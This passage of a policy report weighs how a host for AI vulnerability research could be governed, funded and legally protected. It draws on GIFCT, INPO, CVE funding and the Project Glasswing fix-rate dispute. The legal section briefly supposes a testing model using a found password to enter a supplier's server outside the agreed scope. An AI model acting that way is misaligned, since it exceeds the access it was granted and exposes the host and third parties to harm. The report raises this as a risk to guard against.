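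Eighteen human-rights groups, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, refused to apply for seats on the committee. In a letter published by CDT (2020), one of the groups, they predicted that civil-society members would be "window-dressing". They feared that governments would use GIFCT to get lawful speech removed without going to court, and asked for an outside audit of the database. Staying away also had a downside for them, because it left the committee almost entirely to government officials and academics.

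GIFCT then paid BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on human rights, to assess its work, but BSR kept control of the text. Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021), in *Human Rights Assessment*, found that decision-making power rested "solely with companies" and that a board of four founders was "not a sustainable model". They recommended a review two years later to consider giving companies half the votes and civil society and academics the other half. They advised against giving governments seats.

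The people BSR interviewed disagreed about whether outsiders should have votes on GIFCT's board. Some thought that outsiders with votes would be more committed and would make GIFCT more accountable. Others worried that the companies would "capture" them, and thought critics could speak more freely from a strong advisory committee. A third group wanted GIFCT to remain a body run by industry for industry. Some interviewees also complained of "consultation theater", in which companies ask for advice but do not act on it.

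The advisory committee's experience supports that complaint. In its *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report* (2023), the committee wrote that the board had not consulted it on hiring a new director "despite repeated requests", and had sometimes left it out of decisions about which companies could join. The committee asked the board to hold its own companies to the same standards as other members. It also admitted that it had sometimes given advice late, and thought relations had improved over the year.

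The request for equal standards soon became more urgent. BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility* cites a *Sunday Times* report that GIFCT members thought X, formerly Twitter, was damaging the group's credibility by sitting on its board while Hamas content circulated on X. X later left, which GIFCT said was to focus on its own safety work, so the other founders never had to decide whether to expel it.

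X's departure left GIFCT's board with three companies just as new bylaws allowed it to grow to between five and seven, with at least one small platform, according to the Independent Advisory Committee's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025). In December 2025 GIFCT (2025) announced that its members had elected Discord and Twitch to the board. Neither seems small, and Amazon owns Twitch. Meta, Microsoft and YouTube still hold three of the five seats, as GIFCT's *Governance* shows, and civil society has no votes.

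The committee's terms of reference (GIFCT, 2026) set detailed rules. At least 60% of members must come from outside government. Advisers must declare financial interests and leave discussions that affect those interests, and the minutes must record each withdrawal. The board must respond formally to the committee's advice but may reject it with stated reasons. The committee's chair attends board meetings without a vote, and GIFCT pays both the chair and the committee's support staff. A host could copy most of the conflict rules, but they would do more good if they covered the people who make the decisions.

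New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* questions whether an organisation that depends on its members for money and on its founders' employees for governance can challenge those companies. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, warns that companies deciding together what content to remove, without accountability, could be as harmful as an unaccountable monopoly.

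GIFCT has functioned under company control. It has grown from four members to 39, and it activated its emergency procedure 14 times in 2025. But its founders took more than four years after the BSR assessment to share the board with any other company. A host that wants outsiders to have votes should write those votes into its charter from the start, because founders have little reason to give up a majority later.

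### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The US nuclear industry set up a body that it controlled completely, and many people who have studied it consider it a success. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year, on the recommendation of a panel that President Jimmy Carter set up, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

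A team of INPO staff and engineers from other plants visits each plant about every two years, for roughly two weeks. The team watches operators at work, inspects equipment and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. It reports its criticisms to the company but does not publish them. INPO also rates each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a private annual meeting, chief executives learn how the plants compare, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it.

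Confidentiality makes it easier to admit a mistake, as in NASA's reporting scheme for pilots. It also means people living near a plant can't find out how INPO rated it. In the 1980s a project of the consumer group Public Citizen sued the government for its copies of INPO reports on safety incidents. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the government could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make such reports public.

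Insurance makes it costly to ignore INPO. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities own, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. NEIL insures essentially all US nuclear plants against property damage, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). Devanney, a commentator and harsh critic of the government's inspectors, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

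The Price-Anderson Act also makes every reactor operator contribute, through a retrospective premium, if claims from a major accident exceed the plant's own insurance. Devanney thinks this "suicide pact" made the industry act in 1979, but each reactor's maximum contribution was then only $5 million, compared with more than $150 million now. The utilities probably worried more that another accident would lead the government to shut plants across the country.

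Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the best-known account of how this shared danger changed the industry. Drawing on more than 100 interviews, Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterwards. Managers came to see that a careless company could ruin the careful ones. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, describes it as unusual that the industry oversees INPO but has also given it authority to press individual members to change.

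Rees also shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company a damning letter about its management, and the company's chairman and president soon left. Other utilities could see that if they ignored INPO, they might have to deal with the NRC.

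In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the NRC had caught. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, had earlier counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that were still missing from at least 62 plants. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* blames Congress for weakening enforcement in the 1990s. Both criticisms are mainly about the NRC, but they matter for INPO too, because plants have less reason to heed its warnings if the NRC is unlikely to act.

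It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and utilities had financial reasons to avoid shutdowns. INPO and the NRC still work closely and jointly prepared the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The history therefore supports using industry review alongside regulation but offers little evidence of how well such review would work alone. According to Claims Journal, William Reilly, who co-chaired the US inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, likewise saw an INPO for the oil industry as an addition to strong federal regulation.

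### Would the same pressure work on software?

INPO had few members, and they ran similar plants, so an engineer from one plant could judge another. An accident at one plant threatened them all, and a member that left would have been worse off. The NRC could shut down a plant whose managers ignored INPO's advice. The table compares these conditions with those of the three groups a host would have to deal with.

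| Condition | AI developers | Software vendors | Volunteer maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few members doing similar work | Yes, among the leading companies | No | No |
| One member's failure harms the rest | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Leaving is costly | Not at present | Only if customers or insurers demand membership | No |
| A regulator can punish bad conduct | Partly | In some countries and industries | Mostly not |

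AI developers come closest, because few are at the frontier and their security staff could review each other's work. A visiting team could check how long a developer leaves findings waiting, how many of its reports are false and who can read its store of unpatched flaws. But AI developers compete for the same customers, while most utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and so gained nothing from another utility's embarrassment. When the government's export order led Anthropic to suspend two models in June, OpenAI could keep selling its own.

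The June order also showed that the US government can badly hurt an AI developer, but it was a much cruder threat than the NRC's. The NRC inspects plants and can shut one down for poor management. No US agency routinely inspects how AI developers handle vulnerability findings, so a developer with a bad peer review would have little reason to expect a penalty.

Software vendors are too numerous and varied to police each other in this way. Customers usually blame a phone's flaws on its maker, and competitors may gain sales. The EU can now fine manufacturers that fail to report attacks on their products, which gives them a reason to cooperate in Europe. Insurers could also offer lower premiums to vendors that fix flaws quickly, but a vendor could buy cover elsewhere, whereas nearly all nuclear utilities depend on NEIL.

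Volunteer maintainers can quit, and a group of large companies that rated their work would probably drive some of them away, leaving their projects in a worse state. Such ratings could also be unfair. INPO's members inspected plants that they owned and could afford to repair, whereas AI developers would be sending reports about other people's code.

A private peer review could therefore improve how AI developers search for flaws and guard their findings, especially if a government agency could act on a bad result. But that benefit would be a poor reason to give developers control of the host, because INPO's members had much more to lose from each other's failures than AI developers do.

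### A worked board

Companies sometimes accept less than full control of bodies they join or fund. The Global Network Initiative, which works on privacy and free expression in the technology industry, has an independent chair and gives board seats to civil society groups, academics and investors as well as companies. The Health Effects Institute, which researches air pollution, gives its funders no board seats. A host for AI vulnerability research probably needs some developers on its board because it depends on them for models, but they don't need a majority.

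The board below has 11 members. Anyone may serve for up to two terms of three years, and governments have no votes.

| Seat | Number | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 2 | Developers that supply models |
| Software vendor | 2 | Member vendors |
| Operator of critical systems, such as a hospital | 1 | Member operators |
| Maintainer | 3 | Maintainers who have received the host's reports |
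| Independent security expert, at least one from outside the United States | 2 | An outside nominating panel |
| Chair, with no ties to any member for three years | 1 | The other ten, with at least seven votes |

Board seats in the body do not depend on how much a member pays. Infosecurity Magazine reported that benefits at Akrites vary with the membership tier, and in many Linux Foundation projects the top tier comes with a seat on the governing board. Tying seats to payment is reasonable for a trade association, but it would let the richest companies decide how a public-interest host treated volunteers. All the organisations that signed the Akrites letter are companies except the Rust Foundation.

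No corporate group may hold more than one seat. Without this rule, a company could gain extra votes through its subsidiaries. Red Hat signed the Akrites letter separately from its owner, IBM. The rule also has to cover maintainers, because many of the people who look after Linux and other large projects work for technology companies. A maintainer employed by Google, for example, would count as Google's one member.

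The board makes each of the five decisions differently:

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Admitting or expelling a member | More than half of those entitled to vote, using published criteria |
| Showing someone a finding | Staff decide under rules the board has approved; board members do not see unpatched flaws |
| Hiring or dismissing the director | Seven votes |
| Publishing | The director decides; three-quarters of those entitled to vote can impose one delay of up to 14 days, only to protect users |
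| Settling a dispute between a member and a maintainer | A panel of one vendor, one maintainer and one expert, none connected with the case |

The four members from AI developers and software vendors would need three other votes to appoint a director. The other seven could appoint one without them only if they all agreed. The panel could rule on how severe a flaw is or when the host should publish it, but it could not make a maintainer accept a patch.

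Anyone whose employer makes the product under discussion, or sells a competing one, has to leave the meeting, may not see the papers, and no longer counts towards the total entitled to vote. The rule covers competitors because they could gain from publishing a damaging flaw early. The minutes record who left and why, and the host publishes the minutes once the flaw is public.

### A flaw in a funder's product

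Northgate, an invented company, sells a device that lets hospital staff connect to their work systems from home. Northgate provides a quarter of the host's money, and one of its executives holds a vendor seat. On 1 March the host passes Northgate a researcher's report of a flaw that lets anyone log in to the device without a password. The 90-day deadline is 30 May.

On 20 May Northgate asks for another 60 days. The executive also reminds the director that Northgate will decide in June whether to renew its grant. The host's published policy lets the director give a vendor 14 extra days if the vendor can show that a fix is already in testing. Northgate can show this, so the director moves the deadline to 13 June and refuses the rest of the request. The director records the comment about the grant and reports it to the chair.

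Northgate asks the board to impose the further delay. Its executive and the other vendor's representative, whose company sells a similar device, leave the meeting. Nine members remain, so a delay needs seven votes. The hospital representative wants one because many hospitals could not install a patch before July. The two AI developers agree, but the other six vote against. They argue that hospitals can protect themselves now by restricting who can connect to the device, but will not know to do so until the host publishes.

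On 13 June the host publishes a description of the flaw and instructions for restricting connections, but no exploit code. If the hospital representative had won the vote, the host could have delayed publication until 27 June at the latest, a month earlier than Northgate wanted.

The result could easily have been different on a board like GIFCT's, where founders hold three of the five seats. If Northgate were a founder and could vote on its own case, it would need only the other two founders' votes to win. If it had to recuse itself, those two could still block any proposal that needed a majority of the remaining four members. They might well do so, because the next flaw could be in one of their own products.

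The director would also be weaker if the founders could dismiss them on their own. On the 11-member board, Northgate would need six other members to agree. Northgate could still cancel its grant, and a director who had just lost a quarter of the budget might be more accommodating to the next funder that asked for extra time.

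## Who pays

A director can refuse a funder's request only if the host can manage without that funder's money. How hard that is depends on the size of the budget, most of which would go on people rather than computing.

### What the work would cost

Anthropic does not publish how long its reviewers spend on each finding. Four hours is a reasonable guess, since they have to judge the problem, reproduce it and write a report. At that rate, checking the 28,365 candidates still unreviewed and unreported at the start of November would take 113,460 hours, or about 63 person-years at 1,800 hours a year.

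Fixing would take longer. Anthropic's figures imply that it also had about 4,100 confirmed findings it had not yet reported, partly because of limited capacity, and about 4,500 reports that had not led to a patch. With the unreviewed candidates, that makes about 37,000 findings. Many will turn out to be false, already known or too minor to matter, so suppose 20,000 need a fix and each fix takes 20 hours to write, test and release.

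The table below lists estimated costs for this work, based on an assumed $200,000 per person-year, including overheads. Computing costs are based on an assumed 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens per project scanned, at the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

| Work | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 28,365 candidates | 63 | $12.6 million |
| Fixing 20,000 flaws | 222 | $44.4 million |
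| Scanning 1,000 projects once | – | $7.5 million |
| Total | 285 | $64.5 million |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Checking would cost about $3 million if a review took one hour and about $38 million if it took 12. Better sorting would also lower the cost, for example by catching duplicates before review. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates. But the table leaves out the costs of secure storage, lawyers, staff who deal with vendors, and getting users to install fixes.

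Anthropic's models produced all of these candidates in about a year, so a host that kept scanning at the same pace could need roughly $65 million every year.

The pace of repair so far suggests that fixing flaws is the harder part to pay for. On 22 May, Anthropic knew of 97 patches for the flaws it had reported. By 2 November it knew of 629, an increase of about 23 a week. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the flaws already reported to them, although they will reasonably leave some unpatched.

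Anthropic has announced up to $135 million in donated credits but only $4 million in cash gifts. The credits directly cover only the smallest item in the table. Anthropic presumably also pays the six firms that review its findings, but it has not said how much.

Credits can save labour, however. TNW (2026) reported that the $35 million Anthropic added in August went into a Defender Advantage Fund, whose grants cover patching live flaws, automating repairs in ways other projects can copy, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. If models drafted patches so well that people needed only five hours per fix, the cost of fixing 20,000 flaws would fall from $44 million to $11 million, though those people would still need salaries.

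### Why too few people pay

$65 million is very little compared with what companies spend on software. The difficulty is that a company benefits from a repaired open-source library whether or not it contributed. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

Under the assumptions above, one fix costs about $2,200. If 10,000 companies use the library and the fix saves each $10 in expected losses, it is worth $100,000 in total. But any company that paid for it alone would lose $2,190, so each does better by waiting for another to pay, and the flaw stays open.

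Open-source software can be worth far more than it costs to write. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source code from scratch would cost about $4 billion, and that the cost would be $8.8 trillion if every company that uses the code had to write its own version.

Some companies are big enough to pay anyway. If the same fix saved a cloud provider $5,000, the provider would come out ahead even if nobody else contributed. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described this pattern, in which the largest members of a group pay most of the cost and the small ones benefit without paying. It helps explain why Amazon, Google and Microsoft repeatedly fund open-source security. It also means they will tend to fund software they use themselves. A messaging server that 3,000 small clinics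 depend on may have no user large enough to pay for fixes.

A host can persuade more companies to pay by offering benefits only to those that do, such as early warnings, a board seat or good publicity, but these are also the benefits most likely to compromise its independence. A funding plan therefore has to rely on funders who will pay without getting much control in return.

### Gifts after a disaster

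In April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from the memory of web servers. Much of the world's encrypted web traffic depended on OpenSSL, yet the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit of the code. It also supported other neglected projects, such as the software that synchronizes computers' clocks.

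The initiative did useful work, but it did not become a permanent source of money on the scale needed. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced it with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which took over its remaining projects. The Log4Shell vulnerability was discovered the following year in a library that volunteers maintained largely in their spare time. Donors had given less attention to this library than to the software behind the previous disaster, which had drawn a generous response.

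Alpha-Omega has been a steadier successor. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with a joint grant of $5 million, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*, and it made ten grants to eight organisations in 2023. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists Amazon Web Services (AWS) as a third funder. AWS says the grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better tools for releasing software.

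In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million from five corporate groups for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. This would almost exactly cover the cost of the checking in the table, leaving nothing for repairs or Alpha-Omega's other work.

Having five groups of donors is safer than having two, but all five sell AI or cloud computing, so a slump in those businesses could lead them to cut their donations in the same year. AWS writes that Alpha-Omega lets the investing companies work with maintainers to direct money to the most critical projects. That involvement is sensible for a grant-maker, but it would be a conflict of interest in a host that decided whose flaws to publish.

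The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) hires security firms to audit open-source projects, often with a sponsor for each audit. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) marks the organisation's tenth year. Raising money one project at a time suits audits because they can wait until someone pays for them. An organisation that held details of thousands of unpatched flaws would need continuous funding, because it would have to keep guarding them between grants.

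### The CVE programme's narrow escape

Government contracts can be much larger than gifts, but they can also end suddenly. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, manages the CVE system for numbering security flaws under a contract with CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that the contract would expire the next day, with no renewal in place. Security teams worldwide faced losing the common names they use for flaws.

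CISA found money at the last minute to extend the expiring CVE contract. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension ran for 11 months, to March 2026. Even after the extension, Brian Behlendorf, a long-standing open-source leader, asked in *CVE program averts swift end* (2025) whether an organisation could still count on US government money "even in the presence of a signed contract".

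Several board members responded by launching a charity to take the programme over. The CVE Foundation (2025) argued that reliance on one government made CVE a single point of failure. It wanted many funders and, according to its *Mission and Vision*, a programme outside "sole governmental control". But it did not have the money to start quickly. In its *Frequently asked questions*, the foundation reported hundreds of supportive emails and asked for more financial support.

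In September 2025 CISA called CVE a "critical public good" and said it was evaluating ways to diversify the funding, according to Nextgov's *CISA weighs ‘alternative funding sources’ to preserve cyber vulnerability-tracking project* (2025). But CISA wanted to keep control of the programme and warned against privatising it, on the grounds that private bodies put "shareholder value" ahead of national security. That is a fair objection to handing CVE to a security vendor but a weak one to handing it to a charity, which has no shareholders, and MITRE is itself a private nonprofit.

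The immediate danger has since passed. In January 2026 the CVE Board (2026) was told that there was no "funding cliff" in March and that planning extended well beyond it. CISA and MITRE then renegotiated the contract. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, understood that CVE no longer had to compete for leftover money and now had a protected place in CISA's budget, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

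The new arrangement is steadier but hard to check. A board member repeatedly asked to see the contract and MITRE refused, so outsiders can't tell how long the money will last or what would let CISA withdraw it. The board has 24 members but mostly advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions.

Other organisations have kept their backup plans. The security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system stopped, and the EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own identifiers. In September 2026, CISA said it would continue to lead and sustain CVE (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). By then the programme had published more than 67,000 new CVEs that year. Experts said this volume was the main reason CISA was changing the programme (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). Even if the government pays on time, a fixed contract becomes less adequate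 as AI increases the work.

A new host should not expect the same rescue. The CVE programme was more than 25 years old when its contract nearly lapsed, and security products everywhere relied on it, so its supporters could raise an alarm within hours. Far fewer people would notice if a two-year-old host lost its contract.

### When governments pay for everyone

Countries can free-ride on each other just as companies do. Only the United States has funded CVE, although people everywhere use it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* argues that other countries should contribute money and staff to a more international successor.

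Germany already pays for open-source work that also benefits people in other countries. It started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022 and turned it into the Sovereign Tech Agency, a government-owned company, in 2024. In its first two years the fund committed more than €23 million to about 60 projects, averaging roughly €380,000 each. The GNOME desktop project received €1 million. The agency usually commissions specific work under contract, including the routine maintenance that companies tend to neglect.

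The agency's budget depends on the German parliament, so a new coalition could cut it. Its early spending of around €12 million a year would have covered only about a fifth of the cost estimated above. But the agency would be a valuable funder for a host because it has no AI model to promote and no software product to protect. If several governments each paid a modest share, no single government could end the work.

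### An institute funded by opponents

The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, has typically received about half of its core budget from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and half from the makers of cars and engines since it was founded in 1980. These two groups often disagree about air pollution. Independent scientists choose the studies, a separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whichever side they favour.

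The manufacturers paid partly because the Clean Air Act made them responsible for showing that their emission controls did not create new health risks, and a shared institute was a cheaper and more credible way to do the research. They split their half roughly according to US sales, which made it harder for one company to leave the others to pay.

The institute's best-known test came from the Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993. They had followed more than 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that, after allowing for smoking and other risks, death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA used the study to justify new limits on fine particles, which industry expected to cost billions of dollars. Companies and members of Congress demanded the underlying data. Harvard refused because it had promised participants that their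 medical details would stay private.

Harvard then asked the institute to arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the confidential records. The team audited the data, repeated the original calculations and tested many other explanations for the deaths. In 2000 it reported that the data were sound and that the increase in deaths was almost the same size as Harvard had found. It also found that the effect was weaker among people with more education, which the original researchers had not emphasised.

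Industry and environmental groups largely accepted the reanalysis and turned to arguing about how strict the limits should be. The dispute resumed in 2013, when Republicans in Congress subpoenaed the data. In 2021 the EPA issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not public, but a court soon threw it out. Still, both sides had been able to use the institute's result for more than a decade.

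A vulnerability host could use the same method to settle disputes about embargoed findings. Copying the funding would be harder. AI developers gain if their models appear to find many serious flaws, while software vendors gain if their products appear to have few, so splitting the budget equally between them would offset some of the pressure. But Google and Microsoft belong to both groups, so a government or a foundation would need to supply part of the money to make the balance convincing.

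### Comparing the sources

The table compares seven ways to pay for a host. The influence column describes what the payer could gain if the host had no rules to prevent it.

| Source | Steadiness | Likely size | Influence it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated model credits | Low; the donor can decline to renew | Very large on paper, but pays no salaries | Ties the host to the donor's models |
| Cash gifts | Low to medium; often follow a disaster | Millions to low tens of millions of dollars a year | High if one donor dominates |
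| Membership fees | Medium | Grows with the number of members | Members expect services and a say |
| Seconded engineers | Low to medium; employers can recall them | Valuable, because skilled people are scarce | Engineers may see findings that matter to their employers |
| Government contract | High until politics changes | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The agency sets the goals and may see the findings |
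| Levy on vendors | High once a law exists | As large as the law allows | Little for vendors, more for whoever sets the rate |
| Endowment | Very high | Small unless the initial gift is huge | Little after the gift |

Credits are a better way to start than the table suggests. Zemlin of the Linux Foundation argued in April that free access was the "only way" to get maintainers to adopt AI security tools widely. But free scanning also produces more findings to check, so a host that accepted credits without cash would make its backlog worse.

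Membership fees suit companies that want help with their own systems. OpenSSF gained five members in May 2026, four of them companies that sell tools or services for open-source software. Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026) says members help "drive the strategic direction". Members reasonably expect that influence for their money, so a host that kept board seats separate from fees would probably attract fewer of them.

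Akrites requires seconded engineers as well as fees because their skill is the hardest to buy. Under the assumptions above, each engineer saves the host about $200,000 a year. The host would have to keep a Cisco engineer, for example, away from findings about products made by Cisco or its competitors. It should also hire enough staff of its own to keep running if several employers recalled their engineers in the same month.

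A levy deals with free riders most directly because it requires vendors to pay. If it covered companies with $1 trillion in combined yearly software sales, raising $65 million would cost them $65 for every $1 million they sold. The United States already finances one private watchdog in a similar way. After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors, and listed companies have to pay most of its costs, largely in proportion to their market value. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget, so the board is more independent of the companies than of the government.

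A vulnerability levy would need a law. Legislators would have to exempt volunteer maintainers, decide whether a carmaker counts as a software vendor, and find a way to charge foreign companies. This would probably take years, and vendors would lobby against the levy. The $2.4 billion that Operation Patchlight proposes would be even harder to raise this way.

An endowment best protects a host from pressure by its funders, but it is expensive. If the host spent 4% of the fund each year, it would need about $1.6 billion to produce $65 million. A fund of $100 million would produce $4 million, enough for 20 people. This smaller fund could still do a lot of good if it paid the people a funder might want to influence: the director, the staff who decide when to publish a flaw, and those who compile the host's statistics. Credits, gifts and secondments could cover scans and repairs. If a developer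 then withdrew its support, the work would slow down, but those salaries would not be at risk.

Until it had an endowment, the host could get some of the same protection from a cash reserve. If the reserve equals *m* months of the full budget and a departing funder supplied a share *s* of that budget, the reserve fills the gap for *m*/*s* months. With six months in reserve, a host that lost a funder like Northgate, which supplied a quarter of the budget, could continue unchanged for two years while it looked for a replacement. A host funded entirely by one government contract would have six months with the same reserve.

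## Legal exposure, measurement and public accountability

A lawsuit could empty a host's reserve much faster than losing a funder would. The host would hold secrets about other organisations' products, and people who suffered an attack or a bad patch might blame the host. It would also have to persuade funders and maintainers that its work was useful, even though it couldn't show them all of it.

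### Testing other people's systems

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. A host that scans open-source code on its own machines faces little risk under this law because it doesn't access anyone else's. It needs a water utility's permission to test the utility's live network. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* similarly covers closed-source software only where Anthropic has authorisation to test it.

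Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, foreign governments or a company that wants to sue. Operation Floodlight's national bounty would therefore probably need a new law.

Permission is harder to define when a model does the testing. Suppose a utility lets the host test its billing website, and the model finds a password there that also opens a supplier's server. The utility has no right to authorize access to that server. A human tester would probably stop and ask, but a model instructed to find a way in might use the password. The law applies to intentional access, and it is unclear whether a court would find that the host intended a step its model chose. Written instructions may not keep the model within the agreed list of systems, so the host should block its connections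 to everything else.

### The information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is in force in early December 2026, but will expire on 11 December unless Congress extends it. It first lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The latest extension came in a stopgap spending bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). On 8 December the House introduced another bill that would fund the government until 19 March and extend the Act (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

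*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has been the main obstacle. He will accept a long renewal only with a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Paul is due to lose the chair when Democrats take control of the Senate next year, so a longer renewal may become easier.

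The Act protects private organisations that share "cyber threat indicators" or "defensive measures". Indicators include vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) lists a researcher's technique for breaking into an industrial control system as an example of what people may share. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that meets the Act's conditions (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Protection from liability*, 2024).

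A host would have to share the information for the purpose of cybersecurity, after removing personal details that it knows are unrelated to the threat. For example, if a hospital's crash report contained a patient's name, the host would need to delete the name before sending the report to a vendor. Every organisation that passes the report on must meet the same conditions.

With a few exceptions, a company that shares information with the government is protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's channel. Gold Eagle is in the Treasury, so a host that emailed an exploit directly to Treasury staff might not be protected. The Act also does not authorize anyone to break into a system to look for a flaw.

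If Congress lets the Act lapse again, the host would keep its protection for anything it had already shared, but not for new reports. The host could reduce the legal risk by having members agree by contract not to sue each other or the host over findings shared in good faith. The contract wouldn't prevent lawsuits from anyone who hadn't signed it.

### Competition law

AI developers that compare findings through a host are competitors exchanging information, which can raise antitrust concerns. Under the 2015 Act, sharing threat information does not break US antitrust law. Some companies fear that they would be exposed without the Act, but the Internet Governance Project considers this fear "largely hollow". It cites a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which distinguished technical details about threats from sensitive business information such as prices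 and output. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI could safely share technical details about a flaw in OpenSSL even if the Act lapsed.

The same companies could still face antitrust liability for other decisions they made through the host. An agreement to divide up open-source projects so that they don't scan the same code twice would probably be lawful, since the scans are free and maintainers would benefit. But dividing up the banks that pay for scans would look like an ordinary cartel, and the Act does not protect agreements to divide markets or fix prices.

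Admission to the host creates a less obvious risk. If members got early warnings that helped them sell security products, a scanning company the founders had excluded could argue that its rivals had organised a boycott. Published admission criteria and a board without a majority of AI developers would make that claim harder to prove. The host would also need separate advice in Europe, because an American law can't exempt it from EU competition rules.

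### Bad patches and attacks during an embargo

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights and sued. The following year a judge in Georgia let much of the case go ahead, including a claim of gross negligence. CrowdStrike's contract with Delta limited what it might have to pay, but a host that sent a patch to thousands of strangers would have no such contract with most of them.

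Open-source licences usually help, because they supply the code "as is" and disclaim responsibility for damage. A host is safest when a maintainer reviews its patch and decides to release it. It takes on more risk if it releases the patch itself, as a maintainer of last resort would. The host might argue that the patch is a defensive measure under the 2015 Act, which would protect it for sharing the patch, but a court could find that Congress meant to protect information sharing and not the release of flawed patches.

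New European product-liability rules will let people claim compensation for some kinds of harm from defective software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules exempt free open-source software supplied non-commercially, so a host that gave its patches away would face less risk than one that sold repaired builds.

An embargo creates the opposite problem, because a flaw that the host knew about and kept quiet may harm someone. Suppose a host learns of a flaw on 1 March and attackers use it against a hospital on 10 April, while the patch is still being tested. The hospital's lawyers would ask why nobody had warned it. Under the Act, receiving information about a threat does not create a duty to warn anyone or act on it, according to the text in FindLaw's *Protection from liability*. But other laws or the host's own promises could create such a duty. Lawyers might argue, for example,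 that a membership brochure offering "advance protection" did so.

The host should therefore promise to follow a published procedure, but not promise that members will be safe. It should also record why it kept each serious flaw secret and who could have benefited from a warning. These records would help in court, and writing them would make staff consider those at risk, such as a hospital, before an attack happened. Liability insurance would still be sensible, although insurers might struggle to price a risk with so little history.

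### The dispute over Glasswing's fix rate

A host's funders will want to know how many flaws it has fixed, but even that can be hard to establish. In the November 2026 argument over Project Glasswing, two commentators reached very different conclusions from the same public data.

In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity criticised Anthropic for reporting 37,966 findings by 2 November when its public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. He wrote that this looked like "a staggering failure". The ledger had 7,349 entries. Besides the 217, it listed 4,866 as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Another 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn the remaining 419.

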